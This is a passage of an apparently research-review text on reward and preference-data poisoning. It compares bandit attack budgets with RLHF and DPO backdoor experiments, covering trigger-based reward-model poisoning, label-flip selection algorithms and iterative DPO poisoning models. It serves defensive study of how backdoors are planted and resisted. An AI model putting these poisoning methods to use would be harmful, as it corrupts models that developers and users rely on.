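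An attacker who changes the rewards by a total of $C$ can shift an arm's average by at most $C/n$ after $n$ picks. The learner is certain to keep picking every arm, so $n$ grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. Once $n$ is well above $C/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between two arms' true average rewards, the corruption is too small to hide which arm is better. Zuo proves that if $C$ grows more slowly than $T$, a learner with $\rho=\varepsilon/K$ collects at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward, apart from a term that becomes negligible over time.

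In Zuo's simulation, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.2. The attacker could change up to 1,000 of the better arm's 1s to 0s over 100,000 rounds. On average, the attacker uses up this budget after the learner has picked the better arm 2,000 times, and that arm's average reward climbs back above 0.2 after about 1,330 more, uncorrupted picks. With an exploration rate of $\rho=0.1$, the recovery takes about 33,000 rounds. With $\rho=0.02$ it would take 167,000, longer than the simulation ran. More exploration finds the better arm sooner but loses more reward afterwards, since a learner with $\rho=0.1$ keeps picking the worse arm in a tenth of all rounds.

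To suppress the better arm permanently, an attacker would have to falsify 30% of its rewards. At $\rho=0.1$ that is 3% of all rounds, and at $\rho=0.01$ it is 0.3%. Constant exploration therefore raises the required budget from logarithmic in the number of rounds to a constant fraction of them, equal to the exploration rate multiplied by the gap.

Zuo's other version, the quantal response, has the same guarantee. It picks arm $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda\hat\mu_a/\hat\mu^*)$, where $\hat\mu^*$ is the highest average so far and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the learner favours the arm with that average. This softmax has the same exponential form as the Bradley-Terry model, but it determines which data the learner collects next, whereas Bradley-Terry describes how annotators label pairs that developers have already collected.

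The fixed dataset is the closer parallel to Zuo's defence. Throughout harmless-base, honest annotators compared more harmful responses with less harmful ones, regardless of the reward model's predictions. An attacker who wants harmful answers for everyone therefore faces a steady supply of honest evidence, as Zuo's attacker does, while a backdoor attacker avoids it.

PPO also explores, since the language model samples its responses at random, but the poisoned reward model scores those samples. Exploring more gives a bandit more uncorrupted rewards, whereas on triggered prompts it makes a language model more likely to produce the harmful answers that the reward model overrates.

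### When shared weights stop an attack

In a linear bandit, each arm $a$ has a known list of features $x_a$, such as an article's length and topic, and its average reward is $x_a^{\mathsf T}\theta^*$, where the weights $\theta^*$ are unknown and the same for all arms. The learner estimates one set of weights, so a false reward for one arm can change its predictions for the others. A reward model also uses one set of weights, though a far larger one, for all the responses it scores.

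Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, proved that this sharing makes some bandits impossible to steer on a sublinear budget. A successful attacker makes the learner pick the target arm in nearly every round. Changing the target's rewards would then use up a steady amount of the budget each round, so the attacker has to leave them alone, and the learner accurately estimates the target's true reward. The attacker therefore needs a set of false weights that gives the target its true average reward and every other arm a lower one.

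To state this exactly, write $\tilde x$ for the target's features and split off the part of the true weights that determines the target's reward:

$$\theta_\parallel^*=\frac{\tilde x^{\mathsf T}\theta^*}{\lVert\tilde x\rVert^2}\,\tilde x$$

The attacker may add any vector $\tilde\theta_\perp$ at right angles to $\tilde x$, because such a vector doesn't affect the target. The best possible margin is the solution $\epsilon^*$ of

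$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\epsilon,\;\tilde\theta_\perp}\;\epsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad
&\tilde x^{\mathsf T}\theta_\parallel^*\;\ge\;\epsilon+x_a^{\mathsf T}(\theta_\parallel^*+\tilde\theta_\perp)\quad\text{for every other arm }a,\\
&\tilde x^{\mathsf T}\tilde\theta_\perp=0,\qquad \lVert\theta_\parallel^*+\tilde\theta_\perp\rVert\le 1
\end{aligned}$$

The last condition keeps the false rewards on the same scale as the real ones. The bandit is attackable if and only if $\epsilon^*>0$. In that case, the attacker can defeat any learner that has sublinear regret by reporting rewards drawn from the false weights whenever the learner picks an arm other than the target. Otherwise, even LinUCB, the standard linear version of UCB, withstands every attack with a sublinear budget, without any special protection.

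Wang, Xu and Wang illustrate this with three arms and two features. (Dividing all the numbers by ten would satisfy the limit on scale without changing the outcome.)

| Arm | Features | Average reward with true weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Rival 1 | (1, 2) | 3 |
| Rival 2 | (−1, 2) | 1 |

The two rivals' features sum to (0, 4), four times the target's, so under any weights the target's reward is a quarter of the rivals' combined reward. Suppose the attacker lowers Rival 1's reward from 3 to 0.5 and leaves Rival 2's at 1. The only weights that fit these rewards are (−0.25, 0.375), which also lower the target's reward from 1 to 0.375, less than either rival's.

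Suppose the learner now picks the target often and sees its true reward of 1. This fixes the second weight at 1, so the rivals' rewards must add up to 4, and at least one of them is 2 or more. The attacker can choose which rival looks good but can't make both look worse than the target, so $\epsilon^*$ is −1. Rival 2 protects the learner even though it is no better than the target. Without it, the attack works, because weights of (−2, 1) give Rival 1 a reward of 0 and the target its true reward of 1.

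This protection does not exist if no arm's features are a combination of the other arms' features. Ordinary bandits are the extreme case, with one feature per arm, and by the theorem they are always attackable.

Sharing may force an attacker to change rewards more even where it doesn't prevent the attack. Wang, Xu and Wang designed an attacker who starts without knowing the true weights. For roughly the first $\sqrt T$ rounds, this attacker reports rewards from an invented bandit in which the target is best, so that the learner picks the target and the attacker can estimate its true average. The attacker then checks whether the condition holds, and attacks only if it does. Against LinUCB, the total size of the changes grows roughly with $T^{3/4}$. For 42,537 rounds that is about 2,960 before constants and logarithmic factors, compared with 10.7 for $\ln T$. This total is for one attack and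 isn't a proven minimum. The simulations used 30 arms and ten features, and the researchers redrew the bandit until it was attackable, so the results don't show how common unattackable bandits are.

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, extended the condition to learners that make a sequence of decisions, each of which affects what they face next. Their setting is the linear Markov decision process (linear MDP), in which both the rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another are linear in known features $\phi(s,a)$ of the state $s$ and the action $a$. The attacker now promotes a whole policy $\pi^\dagger$, a rule that assigns an action to each state. The attack needs false reward weights $\theta_h^\dagger$ for each step $h$ such that, in every state $s$ that the target policy reaches,

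$$Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ge\epsilon+Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a)\;\;\text{for all other actions }a,\qquad
\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^{\mathsf T}\theta_h^\dagger=\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^{\mathsf T}\theta_h$$

Here $Q$ is the total reward the learner can expect from that point on, and $\theta_h$ are the true weights. As before, the target must keep its true rewards and still beat everything else. The process is attackable if and only if the largest possible $\epsilon$ is positive. If there is only one decision, the condition becomes the one for linear bandits.

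Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the condition on three simulated control problems, which were a car climbing a hill, a two-legged running robot and a pendulum. None of these is linear, so they trained a network to find features that make each problem approximately linear, then solved the condition for those features. Where the condition predicted success, the attacker's total corruption levelled off every time and the learner adopted the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of cases. Where it predicted failure, the attack failed in 88% to 95% of cases, depending on the problem and the measure.

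Retraining the features on the same control problem could change the result from attackable to robust, so vulnerability depended on the features the network learned as well as on the problem. If reward models behave the same way, two trained on the same preference pairs could differ in how easily an attacker can poison them. Neither theory covers that case directly, because both assume an attacker who changes rewards during learning. Neither group tested a model trained on preferences.

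### When shared weights help the attacker

A trigger gives the attacker what the three-armed example withheld, a way to change some predictions without disturbing the rest. Take a toy reward model with two weights:

$$r=w\,h+v\,(s\cdot h)$$

where $h$ measures how harmful a response is and $s$ is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Honest pairs all have $s=0$, so they determine $w$, say at −1, and have no effect on $v$. On triggered prompts the weight on harm is $w+v$, and if the poisoned pairs raise $v$ to 2, the model rewards harm there as strongly as it penalises it elsewhere. An attacker without a trigger has to change $w$ itself, which every honest pair in the dataset helps to fix.

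A real reward model has to learn a feature for "harmful response to a triggered prompt", which may be why 212 pairs produced only a partial reversal. Once it has learned the feature, the attacker benefits because the same $v$ applies to every prompt. A learner with a separate estimate for each prompt would learn nothing about new prompts.

Poisoning conversations about one subject also corrupted the reward model's rankings on others. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only conversations about murder, at a rate of 3%, the 7B reward model ranked 30.2% of all triggered test pairs correctly, compared with 38.2% when they poisoned random conversations. At a rate of 0.5%, the murder-only attack was weaker: the model ranked 54.4% of the pairs correctly, compared with 42.5% under random poisoning.

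*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) shows how much a large number of shared weights can help an attacker. In its setting, developers use a bandit algorithm to find the best of several image generators. Each generator is an arm, and a reward model scores its images. To save money, the developers replay a stored set of images instead of generating new ones. The attacker can read the stored images but not alter them, and makes a small change $\delta$ to the reward model's weights before the bandit starts.

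Suppose first that the reward is linear in the $d$ numbers that describe an image. Forcing UCB to follow a chosen sequence of picks then means satisfying $(T-K)(K-1)$ inequalities, one for each losing arm in each round after the initial trials. With three generators and 100 rounds, there are 194. Hosseini and colleagues prove that if the images vary in every direction and $d$ exceeds the number of inequalities, a suitable $\delta$ exists with probability 1. They also prove that the necessary change shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt d$.

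The reason is that the attacker can exploit random variation between the stored images that has nothing to do with their quality. The average of $n$ images differs from the generator's true average by a random vector of length about $\sqrt{d/n}$, if each of the $d$ numbers varies independently with variance 1. With 25 images and $d=10{,}000$, the length is 20, so a weight change of length 0.05 in exactly that direction moves the average score by one point. With $d=100$, the same effect would take a change of length 0.5.

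In simulations, the attack succeeded about 25% of the time with no change to the weights, and adding random noise left that figure almost unchanged however large the noise. The aimed attack always succeeded on synthetic data, including against two bandit algorithms built to resist corruption, where changes of length 0.2 to 0.3 were enough at $d=1{,}000$. The evidence at that dimension is experimental, since the theorem's upper limit on the size of the change is much larger. On two published image-scoring networks, tested with five generators and 30 prompts, the success rate was between 90% and 100% for about 80% of prompts. Shuffling the first half of the stored images before the run weakened the attack considerably, because the attacker had fitted $\delta$ to their exact order.

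This attacker edits weights directly, so the result does not show how many preference pairs would have to be poisoned. Someone who flips labels can change the weights only through training, which may not find the one damaging direction. But the result does undermine the idea that sharing weights is enough to protect a model. In Wang, Xu and Wang's example, two weights could not satisfy conditions on three arms, whereas Hosseini and colleagues' attacker has more weights than conditions. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on 42,537 pairs looks much more like the second case, at least when few honest pairs contradict the attacker's goal.

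### Between the reward model and the language model

The remaining possibility is that the poison fades during PPO. Two of Rando and Tramèr's runs at a 3% poisoning rate are relevant because the trigger had reversed one run's reward model more thoroughly than the other's.

| Poisoned pairs | Reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs | PPO epochs | Backdoor in the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
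| 3%, most harmful | 29.0% | 1 | No success claimed |
| 3%, random | 38.2% | 2 | Yes, but weaker than at 5% |
| 5%, random | 28.2% | 1 | Yes |

The reward model trained on the most harmful pairs was almost as reversed as the one at 5%, yet its backdoor didn't carry over to the language model. The less reversed model, trained on random pairs, did pass on a backdoor when PPO ran for longer. If the reward model had been absorbing the poison, the opposite should have happened. These are single runs, but they suggest that the number of triggered prompts in PPO mattered more than how well the reward model had learned the trigger. The murder-only attack is also consistent with a loss during PPO, since the reward model applied the trigger to all subjects, while the finished language model mostly applied it to murder.

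DPO has no separate reward model, so it provides a more direct test of whether one filters out poison. With random pairs from the same dataset, Pathmanathan and colleagues' DPO models still needed a poisoning rate of 4% to 5%, so removing the reward model didn't lower the requirement. The thresholds could still match by coincidence, with exposure to triggered prompts limiting PPO and something else limiting DPO. The training also differed, since the DPO result at 4% came after five passes through the data and the PPO result at 5% came after one.

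Both methods may lose some of the poison's effect because ranking two given responses differs from writing a new one. Suppose the starting model is 100 times as likely to refuse a request as to comply. If DPO on poisoned pairs makes compliance ten times likelier relative to refusal, the implicit reward favours compliance, so the model has learned the poisoned ranking. It still refuses ten times as often as it complies. The same holds for PPO when the reward model prefers harmful answers by a narrow margin. This may be what happened in Wu and colleagues' DPO models. An alternative explanation is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which limits changes in the text whatever the reward model has learned.

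## Does training in large batches raise the required budget?

UCB updates its estimates after every reward, whereas developers usually train a language model on thousands of preference pairs that annotators have already labelled. Averaging over many pairs weakens false and honest labels equally, so it doesn't by itself raise the attacker's budget. The supply of honest evidence matters more, because a bandit under attack soon stops collecting evidence about the better arm, while a fixed dataset contains all its honest evidence before training starts.

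### What the attacker loses when the data are fixed

Suppose the news site shows each of its three articles to 10,000 visitors, records the clicks, and then chooses one article permanently. Article A has about 1,000 clicks, B about 600 and C about 400. To make C look best, an attacker has to delete slightly more than 600 of A's clicks and 200 of B's, which corrupts 2.7% of the 30,000 records. With ten times as many visitors, the attacker has to delete about 8,000 clicks, which is still 2.7% of the records.

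Bandit researchers call this an offline attack. In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018) studied learners that consider who the visitor is. Their attacker could make the learner choose a target arm for a particular kind of visitor by slightly changing the rewards in a stored log. Liu and Shroff studied an attacker who alters the collected rewards before each update of a bandit that updates periodically.

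A one-off attack can still succeed with a small budget if the learner later collects its own data. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) analysed a UCB learner that starts from a log of past records and then runs live. The attacker adds fake records to the log, with rewards in the valid range, and cannot act after launch. If the target arm's average is well above the lowest possible reward, a number of fake records proportional to the number of arms times $\log T$ is enough to make the learner pick the target in every live round, with high probability. No attack can achieve this with fewer, up to a constant factor.

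The attack needs more fake ratings when the target's average reward is close to the lowest possible reward, because the attacker can't push the other arms far below it. The attacker must also add fake top ratings for the target, which genuine ratings gradually dilute. With two arms and rewards between 0 and 1, keeping the target's average raised by $\rho$ until round $T$ takes about $\rho T$ fake top ratings, and holding the rival down takes about $9\sigma^2\ln T/\rho^2$ fake bottom ratings. The total is smallest when two thirds of the fake ratings go to the target. For a million rounds and $\sigma=0.5$, the minimum is about 59,000 fake ratings, or 5.9% of the rounds. It grows roughly with $T^{2/3}$, so its share of the rounds still shrinks as the learner runs longer.

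Both results assume that the log contains only a few genuine records per arm. With a large log, the number of fake records given by Zeng, Poon and colleagues' formula becomes proportional to the number of genuine ones. For example, lowering article A's click rate from 10% to 4% takes about 1.5 fake non-clicks for every genuine record. Offline RLHF is the extreme case, in which the log is all the data the learner ever gets.

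We can roughly calculate where a bandit that updates in batches falls between these extremes. Suppose UCB plays its chosen arm for a whole batch of rounds before updating. Under Jun and colleagues' bound, it returns to a non-target arm only if it has picked that arm fewer than about $(9\sigma^2/\Delta_0^2)\ln T$ times, so its last return can overshoot this limit by at most one batch. The table assumes two arms, 42,537 rounds and $\Delta_0=\sigma$, as in the earlier UCB calculation.

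| Rounds per batch | Most non-target picks | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 0.23% |
| 100 | 197 | 0.46% |
| 1,000 | 1,097 | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 10,097 | 24% |

Batching raises the limit for each non-target arm by at most one batch. This increase matters a great deal when a batch is a large part of the run, but it doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The calculation assumes that the attacker can see a batch and alter it before the learner uses it. This is plausible because, as Jun and colleagues note, industrial systems often choose arms, collect rewards and update in separate modules, and an attacker could interfere when data pass between them.

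There seems to be no published theory of how the budget needed to steer a bandit changes with batch size. *Non-stochastic Bandits With Evolving Observations* (2024) treats delayed and corrupted feedback in one framework, but its result for corrupted feedback concerns rewards that the learner sees immediately. That result bounds the learner's regret by about $\sqrt{KT}$ plus the total corruption, for $K$ arms and $T$ rounds, and doesn't give the smallest budget an attacker would need. *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (2022) notes that when an adversary can corrupt a batch only once, the effect doesn't compound over later iterations.

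### One flipped label gives one constant push

Yang and colleagues worked out the exact effect of a flipped label in DPO on a fixed dataset. They assumed a log-linear policy, in which each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a known feature vector $\psi(x,y)$ of norm at most 1, and the model's probability for that response is proportional to $e^{\psi(x,y)^{\mathsf T}\theta}$. Training starts from the reference model's weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ and changes only the weights $\theta$.

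Write $d=\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)$ for the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected response. The sums over all possible responses cancel, and the DPO loss for one pair becomes

$$\ell(\theta)=-\log\sigma(z),\qquad z=\beta\,d^{\mathsf T}(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

Its gradient is $-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,d$. Flipping the label swaps the two responses, which changes the sign of both $d$ and $z$, so the gradient becomes $+\beta\,\sigma(z)\,d$. The difference is

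$$\beta\,\sigma(z)\,d+\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,d=\beta\,d$$

because $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$. The weights $\theta$ have dropped out, so a flip has the same effect on the gradient at every point in training. If the model already favours the honest response strongly, with $z=2$, the honest label was pulling with a weight of only 0.12 and the false one pushes back with a weight of 0.88. If the model is undecided, both weights are 0.5. They always add up to 1.

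If the attacker flips $K$ of $N$ pairs, the average gradient therefore moves by

$$\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{flipped}}d_i,\qquad\text{which has length at most}\quad\frac{2\beta K}{N}$$

The factor of 2 is the greatest possible distance between two feature vectors of length 1. In a dataset of 42,537 pairs, 212 flips can move the average gradient by at most $0.01\beta$, and 2,127 flips by at most $0.1\beta$.

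This limits how far the attack can shift the final weights. If the average loss has curvature of at least $m$ in every direction, the shift is at most $2\beta K/(Nm)$. A later paper by Yang and colleagues on defences uses the same reasoning to bound the damage to Trim-K Robust-DPO, a DPO variant that discards the $K$ pairs whose flips could have the largest effect.

Not every attack needs a constant fraction of the data, because the curvature $m$ also depends on the data. Suppose only the poisoned pairs have any component in some direction of the weights, as with the feature for "harmful response to a triggered prompt" in the toy reward model earlier. Adding honest pairs then scales both the push and the curvature in that direction by $K/N$, so their ratio, which determines where the weights end up, stays the same. By the same formula, the attacker needs a certain fraction of the data when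 honest pairs oppose the attack, and a certain number of poisoned pairs when they don't.

Training usually stops before the weights settle, but the conclusion still holds if the developer makes one full pass through the data. With $B$ pairs per update, one pass makes $N/B$ updates. Each update moves the weights by the learning rate times the average gradient of its batch, so the flipped pairs together shift the weights by an amount proportional to $K/B$, regardless of the dataset's size. Doubling $B$ at the same learning rate halves the total shift from both the flipped pairs and the honest pairs.

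The experiments also used small batches. Sanderson and colleagues updated their models on 16 examples at a time. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, about 8% of such batches contain at least one poisoned pair, and at 5% more than half do. A poisoned pair shares its update with only 15 others, while the remaining tens of thousands of pairs affect the model in earlier and later updates.

These formulas are exact only for the simplified model. For a neural network, Yang and colleagues show that a flip still changes the gradient by $\beta$ times a difference between the two responses, but that difference depends on the current weights, so it changes during training. A reward model that is linear in its features has the same constant shift as log-linear DPO, but the theory doesn't cover how the reward model's error then affects PPO.

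### Searching for the smallest set of flips

Because each push is constant, an attacker can calculate all of them before training. Yang and colleagues used this to turn choosing which labels to flip into a geometric problem. Let $v_i$ be the push from flipping pair $i$, and let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss, summed over all pairs, at the weights the attacker wants. Poisoned training converges to those weights if the chosen pushes sum to $-g^\dagger$.

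Each flip gives a push no longer than $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ flips. Every honest pair that opposes the target policy makes $g^\dagger$ longer, so if such pairs keep arriving at a steady rate, this minimum grows in proportion to the dataset. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that attackers who add new pairs, instead of flipping existing labels, must add a number that grows linearly with the size of the original dataset.

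Finding the smallest set of flips is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Yang and colleagues propose two approximate methods. One, the Binary-Aware Lattice Attack (BAL-A), relaxes the problem by letting each pair be used any whole number of times, and adds a penalty, set by a parameter $M$, for every use. It then solves the relaxed problem with standard algorithms for finding the closest point in a regular grid, and rounds the solution to "flip" or "don't flip" for each pair.

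The best solution is guaranteed never to use a pair more than once if $M$ is large enough, and to be a true minimum set of flips if $M$ is small enough. Yang and colleagues prove that no single value of $M$ works for every dataset, and in both of their tests the two ranges didn't overlap. On Stanford Human Preferences, for instance, the first guarantee required $M$ to be at least 6.7, while the second held only up to 1.3. BAL-A still found the right flips when $M$ was small, so the first condition is stricter than necessary. Both guarantees also concern the best solution to the relaxed problem, which the grid algorithms only approximate.

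The Binary Matching Pursuit Attack (BMP-A) is for an attacker who can flip at most $K$ labels. It repeatedly picks the pair whose push lines up best with the remaining part of $-g^\dagger$, subtracts that push, and stops when the remainder is small or the budget is used up. It provably finds the right set if the pushes point in sufficiently different directions. This condition is strict. In a synthetic test where the closest two directions had a correlation of 0.197, the proof covered only sets of up to three flips. BMP-A found these sets perfectly, and its accuracy fell only gradually for larger ones.

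No set of $K$ flips can reach the target if the length of $g^\dagger$ exceeds $\sqrt K$ times a number that measures how strongly the pushes can reinforce one another. If the length doesn't exceed this threshold, an attack may still be impossible.

Yang and colleagues converted 20,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences into features with DistilBERT, a small language model, and trained a log-linear DPO policy on them. In one test on a subset of 50 pairs, they secretly chose seven, calculated where flipping those seven would move the model, and tested whether each algorithm could recover them. Both found exactly those seven, BAL-A in 0.69 seconds and BMP-A in 0.00014 seconds. In another test, with ten flips among 401 pairs, BMP-A did better on a subset chosen so that the pushes were dissimilar (highest correlation 0.263) than on a random subset (0.807). The proof covers at most two flips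 for the dissimilar subset and one for the random one.

To see whether the flips changed the model, the researchers retrained it on the 50 pairs. Its probabilities differed from the clean model's by a total of 0.224. Models trained on the recovered flips and on the intended flips differed by only about 0.012. The 0.012 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it hardly changed when the researchers raised $M$ until BAL-A missed most of the right flips. They attribute this to the small size of the subset.

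The tests generated their targets from a small set of flips, so a small solution was certain to exist. They show that the algorithms can find a set of flips once the target is known to be reachable, but not how many flips it takes to reach an attacker's chosen behaviour. Seven flips in 50 is also a poisoning rate of 14%. The attacker needs the features of every response too, which an annotator wouldn't have.

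### A worked model of several rounds

Iterative DPO restores part of what the attacker loses with a fixed dataset, because the model's own responses determine what annotators see next. *LegalDrill* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning in small models, describes a version in which each round trains only on pairs gathered with the current model. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain the internal features of other models, ran two such rounds and used the model from the first round as the reference for the second.

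No published experiment appears to have poisoned several rounds of DPO. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Each round has 10,000 pairs of responses, all written by the current policy. The attacker's target is one type of response, which initially makes up 1% of what the policy writes. A mixed pair has one target response and one non-target response. Honest annotators prefer the non-target response in 90% of mixed pairs, and the attacker flips all of those labels. Training then multiplies the target's odds (its probability divided by the probability of all other responses) by five.

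If the target's share is $p$, a round has $10{,}000\times 2p(1-p)$ mixed pairs on average, and the attacker flips 90% of them.

| Round | Target's share at the start | Mixed pairs | Flips | Flips so far, as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 198 | 178 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 915 | 824 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 3,219 | 2,897 | 13.0% |
| 4 | 55.8% | 4,933 | 4,439 | 20.8% |
| 5 | 86.3% | 2,361 | 2,125 | 20.9% |
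| 6 | 96.9% | 595 | 536 | 18.3% |
| 7 | 99.4% | 125 | 113 | 15.9% |

After seven rounds the attacker has flipped about 11,100 labels, or 16% of the total so far. All later rounds together add fewer than 30. After a hundred rounds, the flipped labels make up 1.1% of a million.

The total levels off for the same reason as in the UCB attack. Once the target fills almost every response, the policy rarely writes anything better for annotators to compare it with. By the tenth round only about one pair in 10,000 is mixed, so honest annotators could hardly reverse the change even if the attacker stopped. But the attacker has to flip many labels while the target and its rivals are both common. In the fourth round this comes to 44% of all labels, which a developer who checked that round would be likely to notice.

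The total depends much more on some assumptions than on others.

| Change to the model | Total flips |
|---|---|
| None | 11,100 |
| Odds double each round instead of rising fivefold | 25,800 |
| Odds rise twentyfold each round | 5,800 |
| The target starts at 0.1% instead of 1% | 11,200 |
| Honest annotators reject the target in 70% of mixed pairs instead of 90% | 8,700 |
| Each round has 1,000 pairs instead of 10,000 | 1,100 |
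| 2,000 pairs in every round always set the target against a better response | 1,800 more in every round, without limit |

Apart from the last row, the total is close to $1.8N/\ln g$ for 90% rejection, where $N$ is now the number of pairs per round and $g$ is the factor by which the odds rise. For $g = 5$, the total is about one round's worth of labels. This resembles the batched UCB calculation, where batching added at most one batch for each non-target arm.

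The rare response's starting share hardly affects the total budget because the early rounds use little of it, but it does affect whether the attack can start. At a share of one in a million, a batch of 10,000 pairs would contain a mixed pair only about once in 50 rounds, so the attacker would need a way to elicit the rare response.

In the last row of the table, the attacker loses the advantage because developers keep including comparisons that don't depend on the current policy. The attacker then has to flip about 19% of all labels over a hundred rounds. These comparisons serve the same purpose as the constant exploration in Zuo's bandit defence. Honest data kept from earlier rounds would also counteract the attack, though its share would shrink as new pairs arrived.

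The fivefold rise is an assumption about training, and it depends partly on the reference model. DPO weights a flipped pair by $1/(1+q^\beta)$, where $q$ is the factor by which the target's odds have risen relative to the reference model. If developers replace the reference after every round, as *SAEExplainer* did, each round starts with a weight of 0.5. If they keep the original reference and $\beta=1$, the weight falls to 0.17 after one fivefold rise and 0.04 after two, so the target spreads more slowly and the attacker has to flip more labels. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Sanderson and colleagues used for DPO, the weight would still be 0.46 after one fivefold rise.

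### What clean later training does to earlier poison

The experiments that come closest to testing several poisoned rounds are from Sanderson and colleagues, who poisoned both the example answers and the preference data that follow them. They tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They say their approach extends to more rounds, but none of their runs used DPO more than once.

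When they poisoned only the example answers, clean preference training with either DPO or PPO almost completely suppressed the backdoor, and all four models gave harmful answers to almost none of the triggered test prompts. In Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning as many as 4% of the refusal examples had no effect after clean DPO. The preference pairs didn't contain the trigger, but they trained the model to prefer safer responses in general, and that preference probably carried over to triggered prompts through the shared weights.

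Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates the backdoor without removing it, because a small amount of poison in the preference data brings it back. In Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the DPO pairs produced harmful answers to all triggered prompts. When only the DPO pairs were poisoned, it took 2% to get the same result. With 2% of the refusal examples and 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, the success rate was only 60.8%, so extra poison in the earlier stage didn't make up for less in the later one.

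With PPO, the attack needed poison in both stages and worked only on the larger models. It failed on Qwen3 1.7B even when the researchers poisoned 10% of the reward model's pairs.

The researchers also ran all three stages in sequence, with 5% of the reward model's pairs poisoned throughout. A clean DPO stage in the middle suppressed the backdoor planted in the example answers, and the poisoned reward model did not restore it, but a backdoor planted during DPO lasted through PPO. They also tested two attackers with different triggers, one in the example answers and one in the DPO pairs, each at a 1% rate. When a prompt contained both triggers, Llama 3 8B responded almost exactly as it did to the DPO trigger alone.

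Clean later training doesn't always suppress a backdoor this well. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on poisoned reasoning examples, then ran two epochs of DPO on 10,000 clean pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. The attack's success rate fell but stayed above 50%, and the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks also fell. The content of the clean pairs probably explains part of the difference, since Sanderson and colleagues' pairs directly favoured safe answers over harmful ones, whereas mathematical reasoning may have little to do with the planted behaviour.

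A deployed model could collect user feedback repeatedly, but Hillel and colleagues ran only one round of DPO. They poisoned 200 of the 2,000 pairs, and the model then gave the false answer to 5% of open-ended questions. In a second round, annotators would have seen that answer in roughly one pair in ten, far more often than at the start, but they did not test whether the share would grow.

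## Does it matter that the attackers could not adapt?

In most bandit attacks, the attacker watches the learner and decides round by round what to corrupt. In the RLHF experiments, researchers poisoned the preference data once, before training the model. If watching the learner is what lets bandit attacks succeed with little corruption, the RLHF experiments overstate how much data an adaptive attacker would need to poison.

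In random poisoning, the attacker picks items to corrupt without regard to their effect. In selected poisoning, the attacker estimates each item's influence beforehand and corrupts the most influential ones. An adaptive attacker observes the learner during training and chooses each corruption in response, using either a rule fixed in advance or the whole history so far.

| Kind of poisoning | When the attacker decides | Examples |
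|---|---|---|
| Random | Once, before training | Rando and Tramèr's main runs |
| Selected | Once, before training | Pathmanathan and colleagues' DPO-score attack; RankPoison |
| Adaptive, by a fixed rule | In each round, from the learner's latest choice | Jun and colleagues' oracle attack; Ma and Zhou's attack |
| Adaptive, from the history | In each round, from all choices and rewards so far | Jun and colleagues' attacks on ε-greedy and UCB; Liu and Shroff's and Zuo's attacks |

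An attacker can keep to a logarithmic budget while observing very little. In the oracle attack, the attacker sets the reward change for each arm before the first round and then only needs to see which arm the learner has picked. An attacker who tracks the history does not need to know the arms' true average rewards and, against UCB, needs an even smaller budget.

An attacker can sometimes succeed without watching the learner. In Zeng, Poon and colleagues' attack, the attacker planted fake records in a bandit's log before launch and did nothing afterward. This takes only a logarithmic budget if the log holds few genuine records. Once a learner is running, however, timing can decide whether an attack succeeds. In Zeng, He and colleagues' film test, well-timed fake ratings succeeded, but the same number added at random times failed.

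### Steering a learner that moves between states

In a bandit, the learner faces the same choice every round. In reinforcement learning more generally, its action also determines the situation, or state, it faces next. Zhang, Ma and colleagues studied this setting in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and found that attackers gain much more from tracking what the learner has learned.

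Their learner uses Q-learning. It keeps a table with one number $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$, an estimate of the total reward to expect after taking that action. In most steps it takes the action with the highest number, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random. After moving to state $s'$ and receiving a reward $r$, it updates the table:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\delta+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big)$$

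Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\gamma$ discounts future rewards, and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the reward, at most $\Delta$ in either direction. The attacker wants the learner to take particular actions in a few target states. Zhang and colleagues define the cost as the number of steps in which the table doesn't yet produce all of those actions. This measures the attack's speed, not its total corruption.

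A tight enough limit on $\Delta$ makes the attack impossible. A change of $\Delta$ in every step can move an entry of the table by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ in the long run, so the attacker can close a gap between two actions of at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20\Delta$ when $\gamma=0.9$. If the best action leads by more than this in every state, the learner eventually returns to the honest policy whatever the attacker does.

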